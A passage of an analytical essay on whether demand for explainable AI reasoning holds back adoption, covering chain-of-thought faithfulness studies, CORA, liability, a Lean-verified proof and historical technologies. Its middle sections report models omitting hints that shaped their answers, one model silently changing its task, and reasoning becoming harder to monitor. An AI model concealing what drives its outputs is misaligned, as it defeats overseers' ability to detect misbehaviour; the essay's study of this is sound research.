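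One model therefore has three quite different scores. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, that his judge had a looser standard, and that the model itself may have changed. The choice of judge alone affects the score. Across all 12 models, Claude Sonnet 4 found disclosure in 69.7% of cases, while a combination of keyword searches and three other models found it in 82.6%. None of these numbers measures how often a model gives true reasons in ordinary work, but they all show that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

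Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. This is a cruder test, but the differences are very large:

| Model | Reasoning disclosed the hint (Claude Sonnet 4's judgement) | Related words in the reasoning | Related words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
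| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

A doctor who reads only the final answer would therefore miss most of what the reasoning discloses. But reading all of it takes time. The median chain of thought from one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, was 3,818 tokens, or nearly 3,000 words, for a single multiple-choice question. Longer reasoning was not consistently more faithful.

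The models disclosed the hint more often when it claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4% of cases) than when it gave an expert's opinion (53.9%). The expert's opinion is much closer to professional work. A referral letter may mention the diagnosis a senior colleague suspects, and a model could adopt that diagnosis and then justify it from the symptoms alone. The doctor would wrongly think the model had reached the diagnosis independently.

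Reasoning can also mislead when it reveals a lot. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined three models, all fairly old by now, that were asked to report what a source said. A Claude model's reasoning often looked responsible, but the model was assessing whether the material was safe instead of reporting what it said. Someone who read the reasoning but not the original instruction could not have noticed that the model had changed the task.

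A reader can check whether the steps in a chain of thought are sound, even if the model didn't use them to reach its answer. This works best in mathematics, where a computer can verify every line of a formal proof. A computer can't verify a diagnosis this way, but a doctor can at least see whether the reasoning misstates the patient's blood pressure.

### Why the reasoning may become harder to read

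AI developers care about chains of thought mainly as a way to catch models misbehaving. They call a model monitorable if a person or program can tell from its reasoning or actions when it is doing something undesirable. This is a lower standard than a court might apply to reasons, because a monitor can raise a useful alarm without understanding the whole decision. But monitors and courts both need the text to include what drives the model's behavior, and developers have quickly become less confident that it does.

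In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable", and more so when they reasoned at greater length. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, was also reassuring. But in November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that it expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grew more intelligent. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

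Training is one reason a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer strengthens whatever led to high scores. If only the final answer is scored, the text before it can take any form that helps, and it need not mention everything that helped. Young describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models learned to exploit planted hints for reward but mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

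Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could make that reasoning less faithful, because the model can learn to write careful-looking text whatever drives its answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". If hospitals and law firms buy whichever product shows the tidiest reasoning, they could unintentionally give developers a commercial reason to reward tidiness, and demand for legible reasoning may then make it less faithful.

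The other cause is that models can work out more without writing anything down. Before each word, a language model passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. It can work out only so much in one pass, so on hard problems it has had to write down intermediate results and read them back. A technique called recurrent depth sends the numbers through some of the layers repeatedly before the model writes the next word, so the model can do more of the work without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this technique (Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026).

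Models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that, in the UK institute's tests, Astra solved mathematics problems that take strong students about 40 minutes without any written working, while earlier models had managed only problems that take about six minutes.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models which are better at predicting the next word after their initial training can also do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's November study found the same relationship. Better prediction is a central aim of that training, so ordinary progress would make written reasoning less necessary even if every developer avoided recurrent depth.

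Developers have made some commitments to keep chains of thought monitorable. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it aims to avoid strong direct pressure on chains of thought and will publish monitorability results for new frontier reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere asked developers in 2025 to publish such results and to weigh monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model. One of them was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who warned in September 2026 against "a race into unmonitorability". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as saying that the ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

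These commitments are fairly weak. A model can come to need less reasoning even if the company avoids putting direct pressure on that reasoning, and the company can still release a model after publishing a worse monitorability score for it.

Some evidence suggests that developers could reverse the decline in monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for helping a reader predict the model's output. It helped in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and in models with no such damage. The method is promising, but reasoning that predicts an answer may still be wrong about what caused it, or too technical for a cardiologist to follow.

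For institutions that insist on faithful reasons from the most capable language models, premise 2 therefore seems to be getting stronger.

### Answers linked to sources

Linking an AI's answer to sources shifts attention from how the AI reached it to whether good evidence supports it. The engineers whom Shah and colleagues interviewed wanted something like these links. They had to trace doubtful parts of AI-made designs back to the written requirements, and a tool that recorded its sources could have spared them some of that work.

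*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a dermatology system called CORA and tests it on doctors. CORA searches a library of clinical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, checks whether it has found enough evidence, and refines its search if not. It then writes an answer with links to the passages it cites.

These links did not reduce accuracy. On exam-style questions, GPT-5 scored 92.7% alone and 93.0% with CORA's library. On cases published after the models' training, its score rose from 77.1% to 80.5%, and weaker models gained more. But Chanda and colleagues compared the systems only on questions where the search found enough evidence within three attempts, which was 45.5% of the exam questions and 43.8% of the newer cases. A hospital that wanted well-sourced answers would have to do without the AI in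 more than half of such cases, or accept answers based on weaker evidence.

A citation also doesn't show how the model reached its answer, since the model may have settled on a diagnosis for other reasons and cited a passage that happens to agree. The doctor can still read the passage, which may be more useful to her than a true account of the model's internal workings. But doctors judged that only 60.6% of the sources CORA cited supported its answers.

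Links also do little to reveal omissions. In one design from Shah and colleagues' study, the tool left out interactions between a car's brakes and its central controller without indicating that anything was missing. Similarly, a lawyer can open every case an AI cites without learning about one it overlooked.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to test whether the sources improved decisions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and its sources. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer. In this test, CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a considerably weaker model than those available today.

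The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Thirty-seven of the 46 doctors did better and one did worse.

The average conceals a serious weakness, which appears when doctors and CORA disagreed and only one of them was right:

| | Doctor saw a supporting source | Doctor saw no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
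| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when at least one source seemed to support a wrong one, but almost always kept their own answer when none did. This fits the research mentioned earlier, in which explanations made bad recommendations more persuasive. Sources were still a useful signal overall, because CORA was right far more often when sources supported its answer.

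With only 23 cases, the true rate could be well above or below the one in the table. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources. Some of the improvement must come from seeing a good answer, and the doctors may have been more inclined to find support for answers they already thought plausible. Perceived support and misplaced trust went together in this study, but the trial can't establish that adding sources made the doctors more gullible.

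CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while doctors who had read its answer and examined its sources reached 82.6%. The doctors would therefore have done better on this test by accepting every answer without checking it, though Chanda and colleagues do not emphasise this. It would be wrong to conclude that doctors should stop checking, because multiple-choice questions suit AI and real patients bring information that no exam question contains.

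Expertise may not keep people from misjudging AI explanations. Ramachandram and colleagues report a 2023 study by Han and colleagues in which laypeople's trust depended on how faithfully an explanation described the model, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already believed. An expert who judges explanations this way will tend to accept errors that fit her beliefs and doubt correct answers that contradict them.

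Explanations seem to be most useful when the reader has information that the AI lacks, as with the asthma error and the employment gap in Chan's second loan experiment. A reviewer who has only the AI's output and explanation is much less likely to catch a mistake, and people who approve hundreds of routine decisions a day are usually in that position.

When AI only advises, linked sources may supply reasons at low cost. They would not help a lender that lets AI refuse applicants by itself, because an applicant wants to know why the system refused her, and a relevant textbook passage does not explain that.

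## What is accepted in place of an explanation

Premise 3 is that the people who can block deployment will accept nothing in place of legible reasoning. This looks doubtful, because professionals rely every day on things they can't explain. A doctor trusts a drug because it did well in trials, a scanner because a regulator approved it, and a report because a qualified colleague signed it. AI could in principle gain acceptance in the same ways, through validation, certification or a person who takes responsibility.

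*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. It concludes that the arguments for explainability count against opaque systems that make decisions on their own, but not against opaque systems that advise a clinician. This assumes that the clinician evaluates the advice, which doesn't always happen.

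### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though researchers still cannot explain why it helps. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such cases that medicine should judge AI by its tested results. B. Chan, in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), calls this the best objection to the view that doctors should avoid opaque AI. Structural engineers can explain their decisions because they understand bridges well, but medicine's knowledge of causes is much patchier. A good trial is therefore often more reliable than a theory of why a treatment should work.

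Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much of the breast as possible would make cancer less likely to return, and trials eventually showed they were wrong. Blackman and Veerapen quote this example and add their own, that about half the recommendations in clinical guidelines have no direct evidence behind them, yet doctors follow them. The second example doesn't help their case much, because those recommendations lack the validation that is supposed to replace an explanation.

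The main objection to the drug analogy, made by Grote (2023) in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is that the effects doctors measure in a drug trial usually carry over to other settings, while a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. The second hospital may have different patients, label its data differently or use another camera. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease beat expert ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many of the images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. Other models seemed to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays but often relied on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

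Even data from careful trials may not solve this problem. Chekroud and colleagues used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs to test models that predict how patients will respond. A model built on one trial mostly did no better than chance on another, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *machine learning based models found to have predictive abilities no better than chance*.

These failures show that hospitals need to test a model locally and keep testing it, but not that anyone must understand how it reaches its answers. Ordinary use revealed the lighting problem in Thailand, and Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings. Understanding a model can still give an earlier warning. A hospital that knew its Covid model relied on printed text could reject it before paying for a trial.

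Chan replies differently to the lithium case. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows what she considered, so she can hold back if her patient's age or ethnicity was rare in the trials, but she doesn't know what an opaque model considered. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with the people in the model's training data. This seems right for age and ethnicity, if the developer publishes those details, but it wouldn't help if the model relies on a shortcut that nobody thought to list.

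If hospitals took the drug analogy seriously, they would have to test AI much more than they often do now. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* reports that fertility clinics began using AI to select embryos without any randomised trial against human embryologists. It also argues that trials should test the AI together with its users, since the result depends on both. Developers change their models quickly, so a trial of last year's version may be weak evidence about this year's. A hospital that accepted drug-style trials instead of explanations might therefore have to wait longer for AI.

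The trial must also test the decision people will actually make, and testing it can be dangerous. A trial that sent home pneumonia patients rated low-risk would have revealed the asthma error, but only by putting asthmatics at risk.

### A proof that nobody had to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge released a four-page note and source code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but no paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without sleeping.

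Mathematicians accepted the proof the next day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's public mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written separately in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. One of them took about 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

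People had good reason to use more than one checker. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that several bugs had turned up in Lean's core checker and other checkers earlier in the year, as AI became good at finding them. He therefore wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false result.

The communities hope mathematicians will explain the new ideas in the proof, but did not make this a condition of accepting it. This is a clear counterexample to premise 3, from a profession with very high standards of proof.

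People still had to judge whether the computer was checking the right claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that leaves out "positive" is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Such mistakes can be much less obvious. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

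Medicine, law and finance rarely have such a checker because people in these fields can seldom define a correct answer so exactly. Lawyers can spend years disputing whether someone took "reasonable" care. A checker also has to take its starting facts as given. It could confirm that a dose follows from a patient's weight, but not that the nurse weighed the right patient. In lending, the correct answer depends on whether the borrower later repays, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have done so.

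For some smaller tasks, a program can reliably check the answer. It can test whether an interest rate exceeds a legal limit, whether a set of accounts balances or whether a cited case exists. Institutions have little need to know how AI produced an answer that they can check this way.

### What good test results leave undone

Suppose a lender's system is right about 99% of applicants. A woman it refuses may be among the 1% it gets wrong, but she can't use that figure to show it. If she knew the system had counted a missed payment against her, she could prove that she had paid. Instead of explaining its decision, the lender could let her appeal to a person who would decide the case afresh. That would be a fair substitute if few people appealed, though it would not satisfy a court that must itself give reasons.

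Tests can detect some discrimination without anyone examining how a model works. A lender's model might be right for 97% of the applicants in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, and for 77% of the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 95%, but comparing the two groups would reveal the gap. The lender could also change an applicant's recorded race and see whether the model's answer changes. That test would miss a model that infers race from the applicant's neighbourhood, however, and comparing groups can't establish why the model refused a particular person.

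Good test results are also little help in assigning blame. A tool may be wrong in 2% of cases, but no one can tell from this figure whether a particular injury resulted from the tool, the hospital's equipment or the doctor's mistake. *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* (2023) quotes the European Commission's concern that opacity could make it too difficult or expensive for victims to identify who is liable and prove their claim.

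Cases unlike the test data are perhaps the hardest. A test on 10,000 patients may include only three with a certain rare disease, too few to establish how reliable the model is for that disease. Grote points out that when a doctor and a model disagree about such a patient, it can be hard to tell which to believe. An explanation would at least let the doctor see whether the model had relied on something irrelevant.

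### What a certificate covers

Few hospitals can test every product themselves, so they rely on outside bodies to examine products. These bodies do not always ask for legible reasoning. A substantial share of the AI-based medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared use models that nobody can read.

The value of a certificate depends on the examination behind it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* notes that DermAssist, a skin-condition app, was only self-certified in Europe. An organisation can also follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, but this doesn't establish that a particular system diagnoses accurately.

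Certification also does not settle who pays when something goes wrong. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explainability matters* that a certified product can still be defective, in which case its manufacturer may owe compensation. Under European law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether a program that misses a tumour is defective or just performs poorly.

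Wei and colleagues want certifiers to consider explainability as well as accuracy. Hospitals could then stop asking for explanations themselves, but developers would still have to provide them.

### Who is liable for an unexplained answer

Wei and colleagues compare two imaginary diagnostic systems. The "Oracle" gives an answer without reasons, while the "AI Colleague" justifies its answer as precisely as another doctor would. In both cases, a doctor decides whether to agree. The doctor's liability would be roughly as follows:

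| | Oracle | AI Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agrees, AI is right | None | None |
| Doctor agrees, AI is wrong | Shared with the manufacturer, or the manufacturer's alone | The doctor's alone |
| Doctor disagrees, AI is right | The doctor's alone | The doctor's alone |
| Doctor disagrees, AI is wrong | None | None |

The systems differ only when the doctor agrees with a wrong answer. If she used the Oracle, she can say that she had no way to spot the error and that a well-tested system agreed with her. If she used the AI Colleague, she saw the reasoning and should have noticed the flaw.

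This gives the doctor a motive to follow the Oracle whatever she thinks. Let p be the chance that it is right, L the cost of full liability and s the share she bears when she agrees with a wrong answer. Agreeing costs her (1 − p)sL on average and disagreeing costs her pL, so agreeing is cheaper whenever p is greater than s / (1 + s). The Oracle needs to be right more than a third of the time if she bears half the liability, and more than half the time if she bears all of it, which any certified system should manage. The calculation leaves out the doctor's own observations, but it shows why Wei and colleagues fear a new kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors agree with AI to protect themselves.

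With the AI Colleague, checking can pay. Wei and colleagues score a doctor's diligence, k, and the system's explainability, E, from 0 to 1. They assume that she catches an error with probability kpE and wrongly rejects a correct answer with probability (1 − k)(1 − pE). She then lowers her liability by checking, instead of always agreeing, if her diligence exceeds

k′ = (1 − pE) / ((1 − p)E + 1 − pE).

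For a system that is right 70% of the time, this threshold is 0.81 when E is 0.5 and falls to 0.5 when the explanations are perfect. Better explanations therefore make it worthwhile for less diligent doctors to check.

The same formula also implies that, unless its explanations are perfect, a more accurate system gives doctors less reason to check it, which Wei and colleagues do not discuss. If accuracy rises to 95% while E stays at 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.95, so almost every doctor would do better to always agree with the system. The formulas are also assumed, not measured. In the CORA trial, doctors were much worse at resisting a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it.

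The analysis also suggests that manufacturers may want explanations more than doctors do, because explanations move liability from the manufacturer to the doctor. But the manufacturer would remain liable if an explanation misled a careful doctor by misrepresenting how the system reached its answer. That could happen often with language models, whose reasoning frequently omits something that changed the answer.

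The Oracle may protect doctors less than the table implies. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product-liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, under rules that the EU has since replaced. Proving a defect in complex technology is expensive, so an injured patient may find it easier to sue the doctor or the hospital. A doctor who expects this has more reason to refuse advice she can't assess.

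### When a signature is a real check

Patients and courts can take a signature as assurance that someone will answer for a decision. Whether that person also checked the decision depends largely on how the work is arranged. Wei and colleagues cite radiology research which found that doctors judge most independently when AI is the second reader, so that they see its result only after forming their own opinion. They are less likely to depart from the AI's result when it reads the scan first. If AI filters out the scans it classifies as normal, the doctor may sign for scans she never opened.

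How much a reviewer can check also depends on time. A loan officer who signs off 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. A lawyer who opens every cited case before signing a brief has checked at least the citations.

Clinicians' experience may also decline. Grote cites evidence that junior clinicians defer to a model's output and worries that this will keep them from becoming experts. In *Lost in digitalization*, Stier (2026) doubts that doctors will keep real control over final decisions, because people tend to assume that the computer knows best and commercial interests will shape how hospitals use the technology. Stier presents this as a warning, not an empirical finding.

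Real checks take time. If a radiologist must study every scan before she sees the AI's answer, the AI may catch some of her mistakes but will save her no reading time. A hospital that bought the system to save time will want the AI to read first, even though this makes her signature a weaker check.

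## How long earlier technologies took, and what held them back

Premise 4 is that demand for legible reasoning, rather than some other obstacle, delays AI. Earlier technologies offer a rough test, because we know roughly when some of them became available, when most potential users had them, and what changed in between. Electric motors and electronic hospital records gave little or no advice, so hardly anyone could ask for their reasons. They show how long adoption can take when legibility isn't an issue. Credit scores, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and a medical program called MYCIN all gave advice, but they differed greatly in how well they explained it.

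### Electric motors in factories

American manufacturers first used electric motors in 1883. According to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, motors made up 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Electricity therefore took about 35 years to become the main source of power, although engineers had thoroughly compared the costs of motors and steam engines by 1891.

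The way factories distributed power explains much of the delay. A steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. The shaft turned all day even if most machines were idle, the machines had to stand in rows beneath it, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant. Most of the first factories to buy electric motors used one to turn the old shaft. This gave them cleaner and steadier power, which printers and textile mills valued. But it saved large plants little or no money, because big steam engines were already efficient.

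Most of the benefit came when manufacturers got rid of the long shafts. They first divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor, and later put a motor on every machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, which meant reorganising the plant. Some older factories kept their shafts until the 1960s.

Factories also needed a supply of electricity. Figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* imply that factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919, so a manufacturer who wanted motors no longer had to build a small power station.

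Productivity gains came later still. David and Wright report in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Motors can't explain the whole increase, since Devine notes that large companies were also becoming better managed in those years. But the long delay is what one would expect if the need for complementary investment, mainly in new factory layouts and power supply, was holding productivity back.

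### Electronic records in American hospitals

In 1972, El Camino Hospital in California had a hospital-wide computer system for patient data, and doctors could order tests on its screens with a light pen. In a 2008 national survey, only 1.5% of U.S. hospitals had a comprehensive system across all their main clinical units, and another 7.6% had a basic one in at least one unit (Harvard School of Public Health, *Study finds U.S. hospitals extremely slow to adopt electronic health records*, 2009).

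The main obstacle was money. An electronic records system could cost between $20 million and $200 million, and 73% of the hospitals without one said they lacked the capital. In addition, 44% cited maintenance costs and 36% cited resistance from doctors. Hospitals that already had electronic records also named resistance from doctors as a major barrier, but they were less likely to name financial barriers. This suggests that a hospital could install a system over its doctors' objections if it had the money.

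In 2009, Congress passed HITECH, a law that paid hospitals to use certified electronic health record systems in specified ways. *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016), from ASTP, the federal office for health technology, gives the share of these hospitals with at least a basic system. It rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 15.6% in 2010, 44.4% in 2012, 59.4% in 2013 and 83.8% in 2015.

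Some hospitals were not eligible for the payments, so the effect of the payments can be estimated. University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports a comparison of 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones. After the payments began, the yearly gain in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 points among ineligible ones. If eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up by as much as ineligible ones did, the payments added (14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 points a year.

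Without the extra 7.8 points, eligible hospitals would have gained about 6.4 points a year. Starting from 15.6% in 2010, they would have passed 50% in about 2016 instead of 2013. At their old pace of 3.2 points a year, they would have passed it in about 2021. The payments may therefore have brought majority use forward by three to eight years. These estimates are rough, because adoption seldom rises in a straight line and many ineligible hospitals were of a different kind from the eligible ones. Psychiatric hospitals, for example, could not get the payments and went from 7% in 2008 to only 15% in 2015, but they may also have had less use for these systems.

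The government paid hospitals about $21 billion to adopt electronic health records. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* notes that clinicians who did not take part faced lower Medicare and Medicaid payments from 2015. Fast adoption did not guarantee that the systems worked well. Vendors had to get their products certified before hospitals installed them, but according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, the programme's evaluations of installed systems were never effective.

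### MYCIN, which could explain itself

MYCIN is the most useful case for testing premise 4, because its designers expected doctors to demand explanations and built the program to give them. Stanford researchers began work on it in 1972. It advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections, using about 450 rules that specialists had helped to write. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) said that both experts and people seeking advice would be more likely to accept such a program if it could explain itself.

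MYCIN's explanations retraced the program's steps. Suppose it prompted a doctor for how long a patient had had headaches. She could type WHY to see the rule that needed this fact, perhaps one that treated a week of headaches as evidence of tuberculous meningitis. Typing WHY again showed the rule that used that conclusion, and typing HOW showed which rules had led to a conclusion the program had already reached. The explanations were faithful because they came from a record of the rules MYCIN had applied. No one can guarantee that a chain of thought is faithful today.

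MYCIN's explanations were also limited. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of a book on the project, acknowledges that a doctor could see a rule but not always the medical theory behind it. MYCIN also could not adapt its explanations to a student or a specialist.

MYCIN gave good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the others came from seven Stanford doctors and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's as acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists, 45% for a resident and 30% for the student. MYCIN was clearly competitive, but the best faculty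 specialist scored 62.5%, which is too close for ten cases to establish that MYCIN was better than every specialist.

Nobody used MYCIN in routine care. Its designers had planned to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978. *Major Lessons* gives several reasons. A consultation usually involved 50 or 60 questions, and doctors did not want to type the answers. They had to enter laboratory results that were already on other computers in the same building. They also couldn't enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it, and most preferred to phone a specialist.

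Even doctors who didn't mind typing would have struggled to get access to MYCIN, because it ran on research computers that hospital wards did not have. The team was not motivated to rewrite it for smaller machines. Medical funding lasted only three years, partly because some agencies wanted a finished product while the researchers still had basic problems to solve.

MYCIN's designers had surveyed doctors, who considered explanations necessary. The doctors may well have been right, and an unexplained MYCIN might have failed even if it had been quick and easy to use. But the explanations did not bring deployment forward, because other obstacles remained. In later work on ONCOCIN, a program for cancer treatment, the designers fitted the computer around a form on which doctors already recorded patients' progress. The program gave advice only when a doctor's plan seemed considerably worse than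 its own. The designers reported that doctors could be persuaded to use this kind of aid.

### Mammography software, which mostly could not

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammograms in 1998. The program marked spots that might be cancer. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram first and then look at the marks, which showed them where to look again but not why the software had chosen those places.

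Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for CAD in the early 2000s. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms, according to a count of insurance claims that Vijay Rao and colleagues published in 2010. CAD therefore reached majority use within ten years. Unlike the study of hospital records, this count has no comparison group without the payments, so the effect of the payments is less certain. Still, the timing makes it hard to argue that the lack of explanations held CAD back.

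Later results on accuracy were poor. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported that clinics that installed CAD had more false alarms afterwards and sent more women for biopsies, without clearly getting better at finding cancer. Constance Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and reported in 2015 that radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists correctly cleared about 91% to 92% of healthy women with or without CAD.

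American clinics adopted CAD for mammography widely, with little explanation and before there was good evidence of how it performed in ordinary use. Regulatory approval and an extra payment were enough. This counts against premises 3 and 4, but also against the idea that validation naturally takes the place of explanation. It is also a warning about what may happen when buyers demand too little.

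Explanations might have made CAD more useful. If the software had displayed its reason for marking a spot, such as a cluster of calcium deposits, a radiologist could perhaps have dismissed more false alarms. But she might not have, since apparent support easily misled the dermatologists who tested CORA. Either way, better explanations could hardly have made clinics buy CAD much faster than they did.

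### Credit scores and their standard reasons

Lenders took up credit scoring under a legal duty to explain refusals. The company Fair, Isaac sold its first scoring system to an American lender in 1958. Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, or tell them they can ask for those reasons.

A simple scorecard makes this duty easy to meet. The lender can find the items on which an applicant lost the most points and report them using a standard list of phrases, such as "length of employment". The applicant learns something true about her score, though she may not learn how many more years in her job would have been enough.

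Small-business lending shows how quickly scoring could spread under this duty. Bankers had long thought business loans varied too much for a formula, and few banks had records of enough failed loans to build one. In the mid-1990s, Fair, Isaac pooled records from several banks and began selling a ready-made score that relied heavily on the owner's personal credit history. In January 1998, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed the largest US banking companies. Scott Frame, Aruna Srinivasan and Lynn Woosley reported in 2001 that 62% of those that answered used scores for small-business loans. The survey covered only large banks, which had the most loans to process and the most to gain from scoring.

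A lack of data probably held back credit scoring until pooling fixed the shortage. The duty to give reasons does not seem to have slowed scoring much, but it may have slowed alternatives that don't appear in these figures. A lender who knew she had to give reasons would have been wise to choose a scorecard over a neural network, and banks' decisions not to build neural networks go unrecorded.

### Comparing the cases

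| Technology | Available | Majority use | Did it explain itself? | What released or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | 1883 | By 1919 (53% of drive capacity) | It gave no advice | New factory layouts and a supply of purchased power |
| Electronic records in US hospitals | 1972, at one hospital | 2013 (59% of hospitals) | It gave little advice | Federal payments under a 2009 law |
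| MYCIN | Mid-1970s, for research | Never | Yes, faithfully | Typing, no link to hospital computers, unsuitable hardware and lack of funding |
| Mammography CAD | 1998 | By 2008 (74% of Medicare screening) | Barely: it marked places on the image | Extra insurance payments |
| Credit scores for small businesses | Mid-1990s | By 1998 (62% of large banks surveyed) | Yes, in a few standard phrases | Pooled data and a ready-made product |

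MYCIN could explain its reasoning but was never adopted, while CAD explained very little and spread within a decade. Explanation was therefore not enough for adoption, and it wasn't always necessary. These cases can't show that explanation makes no difference, because MYCIN and CAD differed in almost everything else. CAD was a commercial product that read the image directly and that clinics could charge for, whereas MYCIN was a research project that required busy doctors to type in information.

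A better test of premise 4 is to imagine that each technology had come with perfect explanations from the start. Factories would still have needed new layouts, hospitals would still have lacked the money for electronic records, and MYCIN would still have been on the wrong computers. Clinics might have used CAD more wisely but would probably have bought it at about the same time. Credit scoring is the exception, if the test is reversed. Without its explanations, lenders could not have met their legal duty, and scoring might have stalled however cheap it was.

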